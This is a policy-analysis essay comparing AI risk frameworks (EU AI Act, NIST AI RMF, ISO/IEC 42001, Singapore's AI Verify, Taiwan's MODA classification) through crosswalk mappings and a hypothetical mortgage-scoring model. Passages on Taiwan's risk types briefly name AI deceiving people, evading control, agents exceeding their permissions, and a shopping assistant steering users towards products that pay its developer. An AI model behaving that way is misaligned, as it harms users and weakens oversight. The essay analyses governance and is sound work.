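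A crosswalk would probably link point 5(b) to A2 and A7. The link is a useful pointer, but none of the set theory labels fits it well. "Intersects with" is the closest, since A7 also covers hiring, school admissions and the allocation of medical care, and point 5(b) also covers explainable scoring models that treat all groups alike. Even that label is loose, because point 5(b) describes a use, while A2 and A7 describe harms.

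The invented figures do matter under the other three frameworks. Under the AI RMF, the bank would consider the fivefold gap between the two groups and how a wrong refusal would affect people, for instance whether they could borrow elsewhere or would lose a home. Under ISO 31000, a loss of $75,000 may be minor for a bank, but the chance of a lawsuit or fine could make the risk much larger. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 would add the effects on applicants. Under AI Verify, the bank would need to show that it had chosen a measure of fairness and tested the model against it.

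Now suppose staff recheck refusals that were based on a short credit history. This cuts the minority's wrong refusals from 90 to 27 and leaves the majority's at 160. The minority's wrong refusal rate falls from 10% to 3%, and the bank recovers $18,900 of profit, before staff costs.

| Framework | Result before the recheck | Effect of the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, by intended purpose | None on the classification |
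| ISO 31000 | Depends on the bank's objectives; the direct loss is $75,000 | Direct loss falls to $56,100 |
| AI RMF | Depends on the bank's tolerance; the gap between groups is fivefold | Gap falls to 1.5 times |
| Taiwan's framework | Probably high-risk under A2, A7 or both | None at the assessment step; counts when the regulator chooses a response |
| AI Verify | Shortfall under fairness, with no overall pass or fail | Shortfall shrinks |

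The bank could report a low remaining risk under NIST's framework for a system that is still high-risk in the EU and probably in Taiwan. Taiwan's result is the least certain of the five, because a regulator assesses a type of use across its industry. One bank's recheck wouldn't count, but the effect of every bank switching to a fairer kind of model is less clear. The regulator could treat the switch as a technical safeguard, which it must ignore, or as a change in the application itself, which it must assess.

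Holiday loans produce the opposite conflict. If the bank used a separate model only for these loans, with the same error rates, that model would fall outside point 5(b). But the bank would still find a fivefold gap if it followed the AI RMF, and a Taiwanese regulator could still find unequal treatment under A7.

### Dhiman's three differences

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, by the programme manager Vinod Dhiman, describes such conflicts in general terms for the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It argues that crosswalks obscure three differences between them. The first is legal status, since the AI Act is a binding law, the AI RMF is voluntary guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard. The second is what they govern. The AI Act covers systems and the parties responsible for them, the AI RMF covers the management of risk over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation.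 The third is whether they treat risk as a list fixed in advance or as an assessment made in context. Dhiman concludes that a firm should record each framework's results separately and never average them.

Averaging the three frameworks' ratings of the bank's model would be misleading, and no regulator or auditor uses such an average. If the bank codes "high" as 3 and "low" as 1, a model rated 3 under the AI Act and 1 in each of the bank's NIST and ISO assessments averages about 1.7. A manager would read that as fairly low, but the bank would owe every duty that the Act attaches to high-risk systems.

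The rest of the account is conceptual. Dhiman compared documents and worked through two examples on paper, one of them a credit-scoring system, and acknowledges that no field study or experiment has yet validated the approach. The paper also doesn't document a case in which a firm relied on a flattened crosswalk and had problems as a result. The only evidence for its three differences is therefore the text of the frameworks, which supports some of them better than others.

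Legal status is the clearest of them, though it can change while the framework stays the same. Colorado's original AI Act made following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A crosswalk that labelled the AI RMF "voluntary" would have been incomplete for a firm in Colorado, and the corrected label would have needed another correction after the repeal. Taiwan's framework is a procedure for regulators, so it doesn't fit any of Dhiman's three kinds of status.

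The line between governing an organisation and governing an AI system is less clear. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is an organisational duty, and the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers what a system does to people. Dhiman describes the subject of NIST's AI RMF as the risk-management function in one table and as the AI system and its social context in another. The distinction still matters in practice. If a bank has a sound policy on testing for bias but no test results for its mortgage model, an auditor of the policy could be satisfied when an inspector of the model is not.

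Dhiman's third difference, the conception of risk, needs the most qualification. The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, much as NIST does, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk over the system's life. The Commission also has to review the Annex III list every year. The Act differs from the AI RMF mainly in who measures risk and when. Lawmakers judged credit scoring as a whole before the bank built anything, and the bank's measurements can't reverse that judgement. Dhiman's description of the Act as list-based is accurate for this example, but it would be misleading for a system that qualifies for the exemption, because the provider then has to look at what the system does.

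One could object that the conflicts between the frameworks are only a matter of wording and that a common glossary would remove them. NIST adapted its definition from ISO's, the EU's is close to NIST's, and Dhiman lists much that the three frameworks share, including documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers.

A shared risk vocabulary would remove some of the disagreements between frameworks. The bank's low result under NIST's framework is for residual risk, the risk left after safeguards such as the recheck, while Taiwan's assessment is of inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. Once the two results are labeled this way, they no longer contradict each other. Dhiman also recommends a shared vocabulary, provided that each verdict is kept, but denies that the three differences come from vocabulary.

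The holiday-loan example supports that denial. Even if the EU and NIST adopted the same definition of risk, the model would still fall outside point 5(b), because the Commission decides what that entry covers by whether a service is essential, not by the probability or severity of harm. To remove the conflict, the EU would have to change the list or how it interprets the list.

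## Merging and splitting in the official crosswalks

Frameworks define risk differently, but most official crosswalks match smaller parts of them, such as individual actions and controls, so readers can count what gets lost. IMDA's May 2025 crosswalk is the best for this because it lists every action that NIST suggests in its Generative AI Profile and gives the matching codes in AI Verify.

Those codes follow the structure of AI Verify. In Accountability 9.10.1, the 9 stands for the principle, 9.10 for an outcome and 9.10.1 for a process. AI Verify Foundation asks the firm to tick yes, no or not applicable for each process and to add details only "if necessary".

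IMDA mapped each of the table's 212 actions to at least one process, for a total of 274 mappings. It mapped 160 actions to one process each, 44 to two, six to three and two to four.

| AI Verify principle | Processes | Processes with a mapping | Mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Transparency | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 Explainability | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 Reproducibility | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 Safety | 17 | 13 | 99 |
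| 5 Security | 14 | 13 | 31 |
| 6 Robustness | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 Fairness | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 Data governance | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| 9 Accountability | 16 | 9 | 69 |
| 10 Human agency and oversight | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 58 | 274 |

Safety and accountability together receive 61% of the mappings. Part of the safety total comes from two processes, 4.9.1 and 4.9.2, on content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how people or software have changed it). IMDA mapped 13 actions to both processes.

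The other 54 processes have no mapping. Six of them apply only to "traditional AI", such as models that classify or predict, and the other 48 also apply to generative AI. The table has no rows for these 48 because it is organized by NIST's items, so a firm that starts from AI Verify has to find the gaps itself.

An outcome can also lack a mapping in the table even though NIST's work covers it. AI Verify's outcome 9.11, on weighing AI against non-AI alternatives, repeats Manage 2.1 of the AI RMF word for word, but it has no mapping because NIST's generative AI profile suggests no actions under Manage 2.1.

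### Nineteen actions in one process

IMDA mapped 19 actions to Accountability 9.10.1, more than to any other process, and mapped 18 of them to nothing else. A reader who knows only that an action was mapped to 9.10.1 alone can't tell which of the 18 it is, a loss of about 4.2 bits if they are equally likely. Across the whole table, a reader who sees only an action's AI Verify codes loses on average about 2.1 of the 7.7 bits needed to identify it, if all 212 actions are equally likely. For 43 actions, no other action has the same set of codes.

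The process is about feedback from outsiders, and its text covers more of the 19 actions than the count suggests. The outcome above it is nearly identical to NIST's Map 5.2, and several of its phrases closely follow actions in the profile by Autio and colleagues. Both, for example, suggest using feedback to detect "subtle shifts in quality or alignment" with a community's values. AI Verify's drafters had probably read the NIST profile closely, but some distinctions are still lost.

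| NIST action | What 9.10.1 keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tests of people's proficiency apart from tests of the AI's capabilities (MP-3.4-004) | Both kinds of test, as examples of feedback exercises | The instruction to keep them apart |
| Involve users in tests that cover crises and ethically sensitive situations (MP-3.4-006) | Prototyping and testing | The situations to cover |
| Meet regularly with those who supply data and algorithms (MP-5.2-002) | Engagement with external "AI actors" | The focus on suppliers, as opposed to those who use the system |
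| Carry out evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or impact assessments with suitable experts or representatives (MS-1.3-002) | Representative and diverse feedback | Red-teaming and impact assessments |
| Check that those who run feedback exercises didn't help to develop the model (MS-1.3-003) | The same check, "where applicable" | Its application to every exercise |
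| Document how feedback affected design, release, monitoring and shutdown (MS-4.2-005) | Evidence that the firm incorporated feedback | The decisions it affected, including whether to release the system |

More detail is lost when a firm provides evidence of what it has done. The only kind of evidence AI Verify lists under 9.10.1 is records that the firm engaged with relevant people before and after deployment and incorporated their feedback. Suppose a company holds focus groups before and after launching a chatbot, and rewrites a confusing menu as a result. It could reasonably tick "yes" even if it had never tested its user instructions, ranked its feedback exercises by risk or checked that the organisers were independent of the developers. NIST suggests all three, and the text of 9.10.1 also mentions them.

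AI Verify's software tool for generative AI produces a summary report. An American customer who received a company's report and knew the crosswalk could tell that the company had done something about feedback. To learn which of the 19 actions it had taken, the customer would need the company's underlying records or a detailed note in the optional space.

Other merged actions lose more, because the process they were mapped to doesn't mention their main point. NIST suggests policies for independent evaluations whose type and thoroughness are "proportional to the identified risks" (GV-3.2-001). IMDA mapped this to Accountability 9.1.1, which covers the firm's overall AI policy. That process uses the same phrase about proportion, but for reviews of the policy, and it doesn't require anyone independent to be involved.

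The loss is clearest for NIST's MS-2.6-001, under which a firm assesses harm to the health and well-being of people exposed to violent or sexual material while they help train or maintain a model. Its only counterpart is Safety 4.8.1, a process for preventing the model from producing illegal or harmful content. The row looks complete, but Safety 4.8.1 protects people from the model's output and doesn't mention the workers. One of the safeguards it suggests, human moderation, could expose more workers to such material.

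### Splits with missing pieces

MS-2.9-002 is one of the two actions that IMDA split four ways. Under it, a firm documents its model, including the proposed use, assumptions, architecture, training methods, data quality and provenance, ethical considerations and legal requirements. The four targets cover different parts of that list:

| Target | What the process covers |
|---|---|
| Safety 4.3.1 | Risk assessment, including intended uses, limitations and any fine-tuning |
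| Fairness 7.6.1 | Sensitive features, such as religion or gender, and the groups they define |
| Data governance 8.1.1 | Quality of the data |
| Data governance 8.3.1 | Data protection, copyright and other legal requirements |

The row doesn't show which part of the action belongs with which process, or whether a firm needs all four. Even a firm that completed all four would miss some of what NIST lists. None of the four covers the model's architecture or a full record of where the data came from. AI Verify covers the first in Transparency 1.7.2, on published descriptions of a system, and the second in Data governance 8.2.1. Adding these two codes would have made the split much more complete.

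One of the four targets, 7.6.1, doesn't officially apply to generative AI, the subject of IMDA's crosswalk, because AI Verify Foundation marks it as a process for traditional AI only. The Foundation marks Fairness 7.7.1, on consulting affected communities about what fairness means, the same way, yet IMDA mapped three actions to it. Process 9.10.1 also begins "In addition to 7.7.1", so a chatbot company that follows all the cross-references will reach a process marked as not applying to its product.

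The other four-way split works better. GV-2.1-001 concerns communication about incidents, and its four targets cover a general communication policy, notices to users, reports of security holes, and incident handling inside the firm. These are different jobs, often for different staff, and a firm that did all four would have done most of what NIST suggests.

### Risk labels

Autio and colleagues tag each suggested action with the risks it addresses, mostly from a list of twelve. The 19 actions mapped to 9.10.1 together carry nine of the twelve tags, including data privacy, harmful bias and information security. IMDA's table contains only codes, so it shows none of these tags. Its colours mark only the four functions of the AI RMF, which the first two letters of each code already show.

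A reader who relies on the crosswalk loses most of NIST's references to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NIST attaches a CBRN tag to 31 actions, which IMDA mapped to 18 AI Verify processes. Only four of the 18 mention such weapons, and 23 of the 31 actions, including six mapped to 9.10.1, are mapped only to processes that don't. A safety team could sort NIST's list by this tag to check its work on weapons risks. If it switched to AI Verify through the crosswalk, it would mostly find general instructions on risk assessment, feedback and policy.

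Anyone who has both documents can restore the tags by looking up the NIST codes, though this is tedious for 212 rows. A firm whose records contain only AI Verify codes would first have to work out which NIST actions those codes correspond to.

### Reproducibility and human oversight

Reproducibility has a zero even though NIST's profile has several relevant actions, because IMDA mapped them elsewhere. MG-3.2-003 includes documenting the settings and training process of a pre-trained model. AI Verify's Reproducibility 3.1.1 covers tracking the settings and source data of each version of a model, but IMDA mapped MG-3.2-003 only to 8.1.1, on data quality. MS-2.3-002 is about testing claims of what a model can do. Reproducibility 3.12.1 is close, since it covers testing a vendor's claims about accuracy, but IMDA chose Safety 4.1.1.

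IMDA mapped one NIST action, on recording when people override the system's decisions, to AI Verify's principle on human agency and oversight. NIST tags 58 actions with "Human-AI Configuration", its name for risks such as overreliance on AI and emotional attachment to it, and IMDA mapped none of them to that principle. Many of the 58 belong elsewhere because they concern training, contracts or privacy. But process 10.1.1 under the principle covers keeping reviewers separate from those who train and deploy models, and NIST's actions on independent evaluation and independent feedback both seem to fit it at least as well as the processes IMDA mapped them to.

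A principle's total in the crosswalk therefore depends partly on where IMDA chose to file actions that could have gone in several places. A company that used the totals to judge where AI Verify goes beyond NIST would overestimate the difference on reproducibility and oversight.

### The 2023 table

The same two principles look very different in the 2023 crosswalk, which matches AI Verify to the 19 categories of the AI RMF. NIST lists reproducibility in 11 of those categories and human agency and oversight in 13. Much of the difference comes from how broad the entries are. Measure 2, on evaluating AI systems for trustworthy characteristics, is so broad that its row includes all eleven AI Verify principles. That row hardly helps a reader narrow down the relevant principles, whereas most rows of the 2025 table list one process and leave out other plausible ones.

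AI Verify combines descriptions of good practice with software that tests models for properties such as robustness. FPF explains that the 2023 crosswalk left these tests out because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to match them with. It adds that the tests can still help a firm achieve NIST's outcomes, for instance by measuring whether error rates differ between groups.

By 2025 NIST had suggested specific tests for generative AI, and IMDA made 12 links from NIST's actions to three of AI Verify's five technical-testing processes. The other two processes apply only to traditional AI. Nine of the 12 links lead to Safety 4.1.1, which calls for regular testing for harms such as hallucination and toxic language. The NIST actions behind those nine links include red-teaming for leaks of personal data and for attacks that hide instructions in a prompt, as well as measuring bias. A set of toxicity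 scores could therefore serve as evidence for 4.1.1 without showing whether a system leaks personal data.

The two tables also use different editions of AI Verify, and some codes changed meaning between editions. In the 2023 crosswalk, all three NIST categories on third parties (Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3) mapped to Accountability 9.5, among other codes. In the 2025 edition, 9.5 covers roles inside the organisation, and responsibilities between suppliers and customers are in 9.7. A firm that used the old crosswalk with the new edition could document its internal committees and wrongly believe it had dealt with its suppliers.

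Other codes refer to a section 12, which the 2025 edition doesn't have. The 2023 table cites that section, "Organisational Considerations", in six rows, and AI Verify Foundation also used it in its 2024 crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. A missing code is less dangerous than one whose meaning has changed, because the reader notices the problem.

### Inventory and decommissioning in the ISO tables

Govern 1.6 in the AI RMF covers keeping an inventory of AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's priorities. The ISO/IEC 42001 table that Microsoft supplied and NIST hosts splits this outcome into five entries: resource documentation, data, tooling, computing and human resources. All five concern what a firm needs to build and run AI, and none of their titles includes a list of the systems themselves. A bank could record the staff, data and servers behind its mortgage model and still not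 know that its marketing department had bought a chatbot.

Singapore's AI Verify later combined these ideas in a single control, outcome 9.12. It begins almost like Govern 1.6 and then lists data, tooling, computing and human resources, the same headings as in ISO/IEC 42001. The process under it covers an inventory, but the evidence requested is only that the firm considered its resources and risk priorities, which it could apparently show without an inventory.

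The 2025 crosswalk uses this control inconsistently. NIST's action GV-1.6-002 covers exempting generative AI built into other software from the inventory. The closest match in AI Verify is 9.12.1, which has the same exemption in nearly the same words, but IMDA mapped the action only to Security 5.5.1, on protecting AI-related assets.

Merging loses some of NIST's guidance on decommissioning. Govern 1.7 concerns retiring AI systems safely, and its only ISO counterpart in Microsoft's table is B.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring". Fourteen other NIST subcategories also map to that entry. Monitoring may show that a firm should retire a system, but retirement brings its own tasks, such as deleting data and warning people who depend on the service. Manage 2.4, on switching off systems that misbehave, has four ISO counterparts, but B.6.2.6 is not among them. The mapping to AI Verify is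 better here because AI Verify has a decommissioning process (9.4.1) that covers both deleting data and warning users, and IMDA mapped both of NIST's actions under Govern 1.7 to it.

Microsoft's table has a counterpart for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, but NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which covers a standard on impact assessments, has only a dash for eight of the 19 categories. These include all three categories on third parties, so a firm that builds on another company's model can see that it should look elsewhere for guidance on suppliers. The table doesn't define the dash, but a dash is still more informative than a weak match would be.

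### Drafts, slips and NIST's conditions

Both tables use drafts of the ISO standards. Microsoft worked from a final draft, a stage at which ISO normally allows only editorial changes. Its table can be partly checked against AI Verify Foundation's 2024 crosswalk, which was made after ISO published the standard. Twelve controls in that crosswalk, from A.2.2 to A.5.3, have the same numbers and titles as their counterparts in Microsoft's table, except that Microsoft's codes begin with B because they cite Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls in Annex A. This match supports continuing to use those twelve codes, but it doesn't show whether ISO changed any wording beneath the titles.

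The ISO/IEC 42005 table is more likely to differ from the published standard, because it is based on an earlier kind of draft that national bodies still comment on and ISO can still change in substance. NIST lists the table under August 2025, and ISO published the standard that year. The table has no note on what changed after the draft, so a firm should check every clause it relies on against the published text.

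The table for ISO/IEC 23894 shows that crosswalks can be updated. INCITS, an American standards committee, supplied a version based on the published standard, and NIST marks the earlier one, based on a draft, as superseded. In the new version, NIST explains whether a row includes all the parts of a clause or only some, and says that clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, has no counterpart. These are improvements, but the table has only four rows, one for each function of the AI RMF. The claim that clause 6.2 has no counterpart is also debatable, because the Govern row includes clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, and the AI RMF has a category, Govern 5, on engaging with the people involved in or affected by AI.

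Microsoft's table also contains plain mistakes. The row for Govern 3.2 lists "B.3.2 Management review inputs", but elsewhere in the table B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" and management review inputs are clause 9.3.2. A reader can't tell which one Microsoft meant. Another row lists "B.2.2 Customers", but B.2.2 is the AI policy and customers are in B.10.4. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different targets, so a reader who stops at the first row misses the second.

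NIST staff check each crosswalk against a set of conditions before posting it. This wouldn't catch most of these problems, because the conditions require accuracy only about the AI RMF. The maker doesn't have to use the current edition of the other document, explain how they chose the mappings or label the relationships. The crosswalk with the repeated Govern 5.2 was also posted, even though that error is on the AI RMF side of the table.

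### The defence that crosswalks are only finding aids

The makers of these tables could reply that they never meant to show equivalence, and the cautious descriptions by IMDA and NIST support this. On this view, 19 actions can map to one process just as 19 entries in a book's index can point to one page, and the reader is expected to look up the process and read it.

This is a good answer to much of the criticism of merging. A compliance officer who looks up 9.10.1 will find most of the 19 actions there in some form, and the lack of relationship labels does little harm to someone who reads both texts. The answer is less convincing about how people present the tables. FPF acknowledges that the 2023 mapping isn't one-to-one, but says that a NIST category has "multiple equivalents" in AI Verify and that the crosswalk prepares the way for "interchangeable use of frameworks". A firm that took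 this literally would treat the tables as proof of compliance.

Several rows also fail as finding aids because they point to the wrong place. The row for the inventory exemption points to asset security, although AI Verify has a nearly identical passage elsewhere. MS-3.3-001, on how AI-generated content might affect different social, economic and cultural groups, is mapped only to 11.1.1, which is about the natural environment. A firm that followed this row would collect figures on energy and water use to assess social harm. The process on individuals and society is the next one, 11.2.1.

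IMDA could easily fix these mistakes by correcting the codes, adding each process's title and the NIST risk tags, and stating which edition of AI Verify the table uses. It would not have to claim that any two entries are equivalent.

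## Taiwan's twenty risk types compared with an international list

Readers can find the mistakes in Singapore's crosswalk because IMDA published its mappings. MODA published no mappings with Taiwan's AI risk classification framework, whose two appendices are a checklist for regulators and a table of example harms. MODA's English web page, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, describes the framework as "aligned with international standards" without naming any. The only way to test that description is to compare MODA's list with an international one, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository.

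*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) extracted 1,612 risks from 65 earlier taxonomies and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks. According to the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the current database holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, still in 24 subdomains.

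### How a regulator uses Taiwan's list

The framework took effect when MODA announced it on 7 July, according to *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). Group A has eight types of defect in an AI system's technical design. Group B has six problems that arise after deployment from how people operate and interact with a system. Group C has six effects on society and the environment.

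MODA has regulators run every application through four steps. Suppose the labour ministry does this for software that ranks job applicants:

1. **Inventory.** The ministry describes what the software does, what kind of AI it uses, and who develops it, uses it or feels its effects.
2. **Identify.** The ministry goes through all twenty types and marks each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It would probably mark "yes" for lack of transparency (A2), privacy (A5), discrimination (A7) and overreliance (B1).
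3. **Assess.** For each "yes", the ministry decides whether the software could seriously harm any of the six protected interests. MODA's table of examples has systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as a serious harm to fundamental rights, so the answer under A7 is probably yes. The ministry must ignore existing safeguards here, because MODA bases this step on inherent risk. Taiwan's Employment Service Act already bans several kinds of discrimination in hiring, as 林 (2026), in *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫*, explains, but that doesn't count yet.
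4. **Respond.** Now the Act counts. The ministry rates how well existing measures cover each risk, plans new ones where the coverage is partial or worse, and notes whether each new measure could hold back innovation.

The only threshold is possible serious harm. If the ministry finds it under any of the twenty types, the whole application is high-risk, and the ministry must require warnings and settle who is liable. If the ministry can't tell, it can mark "hard to judge", but must then monitor the application and reassess it at the next inventory.

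Under this threshold, a regulator who files a harm under the wrong type will still classify the application as high-risk, though the mistake could lead to the wrong response. A gap in the list is more serious, because the regulator may never assess a harm that fits none of the types. MODA asks regulators to watch for new risks outside the list, but the checklist's instructions are to assess only the twenty.

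### The two lists side by side

The table pairs each of MODA's types, in English translation, with the subdomains from Slattery and colleagues whose descriptions are closest in meaning.

| MODA's type | Closest MIT subdomain | What differs in MODA's version |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Security holes and attacks | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Very little |
| A2 Lack of transparency or explainability | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Very little |
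| A3 AI behaviour departs from human intent and social values | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Concerns behaviour, not an AI's own goals |
| A4 AI has dangerous capabilities | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Names fewer capabilities |
| A5 Harm to privacy and breach of data-protection rules | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Centres on lawful use of training data |
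| A6 Possible infringement of intellectual property | None, though 2.1 mentions leaks of confidential intellectual property | Addition |
| A7 Unfair discrimination or bias | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Merges two subdomains and leaves out misrepresentation |
| A8 False or misleading information | 3.1 False or misleading information; part of 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem | Adds the effect on society when errors spread widely |
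| B1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Very little |
| B2 Loss of human autonomy | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Very little |
| B3 Generation of illegal content | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Covers content that is illegal, not content that is harmful |
| B4 Fraud and abuse of deepfakes | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Adds manipulation of public opinion |
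| B5 Use in cyberattacks | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Covers cyberattacks only |
| B6 AI agents acting outside their authority | Part of 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Adds single agents that exceed their permissions |
| C1 Disordered competition between firms and between states | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Very little |
| C2 Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Very little |
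| C3 Greater inequality and lower job quality | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Very little |
| C4 Damage to the value of human creative work | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Leaves out coding and invention |
| C5 Environmental harm | 6.6 Environmental harm | Stresses energy use, not hardware |
| C6 Cognitive warfare and information sovereignty | Parts of 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale and of 3.2 | Covers political influence, not surveillance |
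| None | 6.5 Governance failure | Omission |
| None | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Omission |
| None | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Omission |

Eleven of the twenty types (A1, A2, A4, B1, B2, B4 and C1 to C5) closely match MIT's entries. Counting partial matches, Taiwan's list covers 21 of the 24 subdomains. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered eight on average, and none covered more than 19. Taiwan's list is therefore unusually broad, although a stricter reader who rejected three of the partial matches would place it within the range of those earlier documents.

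The resemblance sometimes extends to details. A2 and MIT's 7.4 describe the same consequences in the same order, from mistrust to trouble correcting errors. MODA also had time to use MIT's list. The ministry's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* dates its work on the framework to 2025, a year after the list came out.

MODA calls its table a compilation of known risks and doesn't name a source. Slattery and colleagues built their categories from earlier taxonomies, so both lists could have taken their wording from a third document. The table above therefore compares the two lists but doesn't show that MODA started from MIT's list and then removed or rewrote entries.

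### What MODA changed between March and July

An earlier Taiwanese list shows some of MODA's own edits. It appears in *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), a human-rights assessment that MODA (數發部) prepared with other agencies and finished in March. The questionnaire in its appendix describes 18 risk types in three groups, recognisably an earlier version of the twenty.

By July MODA had added the types on agents (B6) and cognitive warfare (C6). It had also changed the second group's name to refer to operation and human–machine interaction instead of the use and misuse of AI. The new name suits overreliance but not cyberattacks, in which criminals misuse a system that works as designed. MODA also dropped details from many descriptions, and most of these details have close counterparts in MIT's list.

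| Type | In the March description but not in July's | Similar wording in MIT's list |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Weaknesses in toolchains and connected external tools | Software development toolchains |
| A3 | Deceiving people, evading control, self-improvement beyond human control | Deception, seeking power, self-proliferation |
| A5 | Models that memorise or leak personal data, or infer private facts | Memorising, leaking and inferring |
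| A7 | Unfair portrayal of groups | Unfair representation of groups |
| A8 | A statement that these errors are accidental | "Inadvertently" |
| B1 | Mistaking an AI for something with real feelings | Anthropomorphising |
| B2 | Losing control over the direction of one's life | Losing the ability to shape one's life |
| C5 | Mining and processing rare metals for hardware | Materials in AI hardware |

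In these details, the July list differs more from MIT's than the March list did. Brevity may explain much of this. The July version of A4, on dangerous capabilities, restores part of what A3 lost by adding systems that acquire resources on their own, develop new abilities or get out of control.

The cut to A5 matters more. Its July description covers whether a developer has a legal basis for using personal data in training, keeps to the stated purpose and protects the data. The March description directly covered cases such as a shop's model inferring from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. Under the July version, a regulator would have to rely on the word "privacy" in A5's title, because the shop may have trained the model lawfully and leaked nothing.

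In March, A8 covered only accidental errors, such as a chatbot inventing a medical fact. The sentence that set this limit is now missing, so A8 overlaps with C6, which covers deliberate campaigns. MODA's examples under both types include false emergency or public-health information that leads to deaths and injuries. A regulator could file this harm under either type, but the remedies differ. Accuracy tests can reduce a chatbot's mistakes but won't stop someone from spreading falsehoods on purpose.

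C5 no longer mentions mining, even though Taiwan makes a large share of the world's AI hardware. The July description is general enough to cover mining, but all its examples concern energy and emissions.

### Omissions, and what the examples bring back

Lack of capability or robustness is the most important of the three omissions. It means that a system doesn't work reliably, especially in unfamiliar conditions. It accounts for 9% of the risks in the database that Slattery and colleagues describe, more than any other subdomain, and 56% of their documents mention it. It is also a concern in Taiwan, where MODA's summary of the AI Basic Act includes security measures to ensure "system robustness".

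A self-driving bus that brakes too late in heavy rain fits best under A4, where one example is an automated system that runs out of control and causes an industrial or traffic accident. But the description of A4 is about abilities such as deception and manipulation, so few transport officials would look there for a braking failure. A1 doesn't apply because nobody has attacked the bus, and A8 doesn't apply because the bus hasn't given anyone false information in the sense meant there.

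The order of the steps makes this worse. Regulators identify risks from the list of types in step two, but MODA refers them to the examples only in step three. An official who reads the description of A4 and marks "no" has no reason to look at its examples, so the examples can make up for an omission only if the official reads ahead.

The same weakness affects two subjects that only seem to be missing. MIT's 4.1 includes malicious surveillance, and its 4.2 includes chemical, biological and other weapons. The closest Taiwanese types, C6 and B5, mention neither. But MODA lists the abuse of biometric identification and mass surveillance as an example under A5, and help with obtaining information on controlled dangerous substances as one under A4. Autonomous weapons have no example, which is consistent with the exclusion of military uses. But the exclusion isn't applied strictly, because an example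 under A2 concerns important defence systems whose algorithms nobody can audit.

MODA notes that the examples aren't real Taiwanese cases and don't replace a regulator's case-by-case judgement. The table sets the twenty types against the six interests, and 60 of its 120 cells contain an example. Only two examples concern the natural environment: a pollution monitor that fails and lets harmful substances escape, and the effect of data centres on the country's carbon target. A busy official might wrongly take an empty cell to mean that such a harm is impossible.

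Leaving out governance failure, MIT's term for laws and oversight that don't keep up with AI, is easier to defend. Step four is meant to find gaps in the law, so a separate risk type would partly repeat it. But the checklist misses failures by the regulator itself. The official who rates how well existing measures cover a risk works for the body that wrote or enforces many of them, and may be slow to report that a good rule goes unenforced.

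The third omission, AI welfare and rights, concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be able to feel. It makes up less than 1% of MIT's risks. Harm to an AI wouldn't count as harm to any of MODA's six interests, so a row for it wouldn't have affected the high-risk decision.

### Types that depend on existing law

B3 covers content that breaks existing law, such as child sexual exploitation material, incitement to violence and false advertising. MIT's 1.2 covers harmful or inappropriate content, whether or not it is legal. The two overlap only partly. False advertising falls under B3 but hardly fits 1.2, while a chatbot that gives a teenager extreme dieting tips fits 1.2 but may not break any law.

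The framework is meant to help regulators find gaps in the law, but B3 leaves out harmful content that no law covers. Regulators must ignore the protective effect of existing law when they assess a risk, yet they need that law to identify a risk under B3. If the legislature repealed a ban, the content it covered would no longer count as B3, even though the harm was unchanged.

Limiting the type to illegal content also has the advantage of keeping ministries from labelling lawful speech a risk, though MODA doesn't give this as its reason. The experts it surveyed in early 2026 judged a wider category, "illegal or harmful" content, which came second among the 18 types in MODA's ranking. Their concern therefore doesn't show that the narrower July type is enough.

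A5 has a milder version of the problem, because its title includes privacy in general. A6, on intellectual property, also depends on what the law protects, but this is hard to avoid because infringement is a legal concept.

### Behaviour, agents and cognitive warfare

A3's March title referred to a conflict between an AI's goals and human values, much like MIT's 7.1. Its July title refers to behaviour that departs from human intent and social values. The July wording is more practical for a regulator, who can observe what a system does but can't easily find out whether it has goals.

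The new description measures behaviour against the developer's intention or society's ethics, while MIT's version also mentions users' goals. Suppose a shopping assistant steers customers towards products that earn its developer a higher commission. It does what the developer intended but works against its users. A regulator could apply A3 only by arguing that the practice violates society's ethics.

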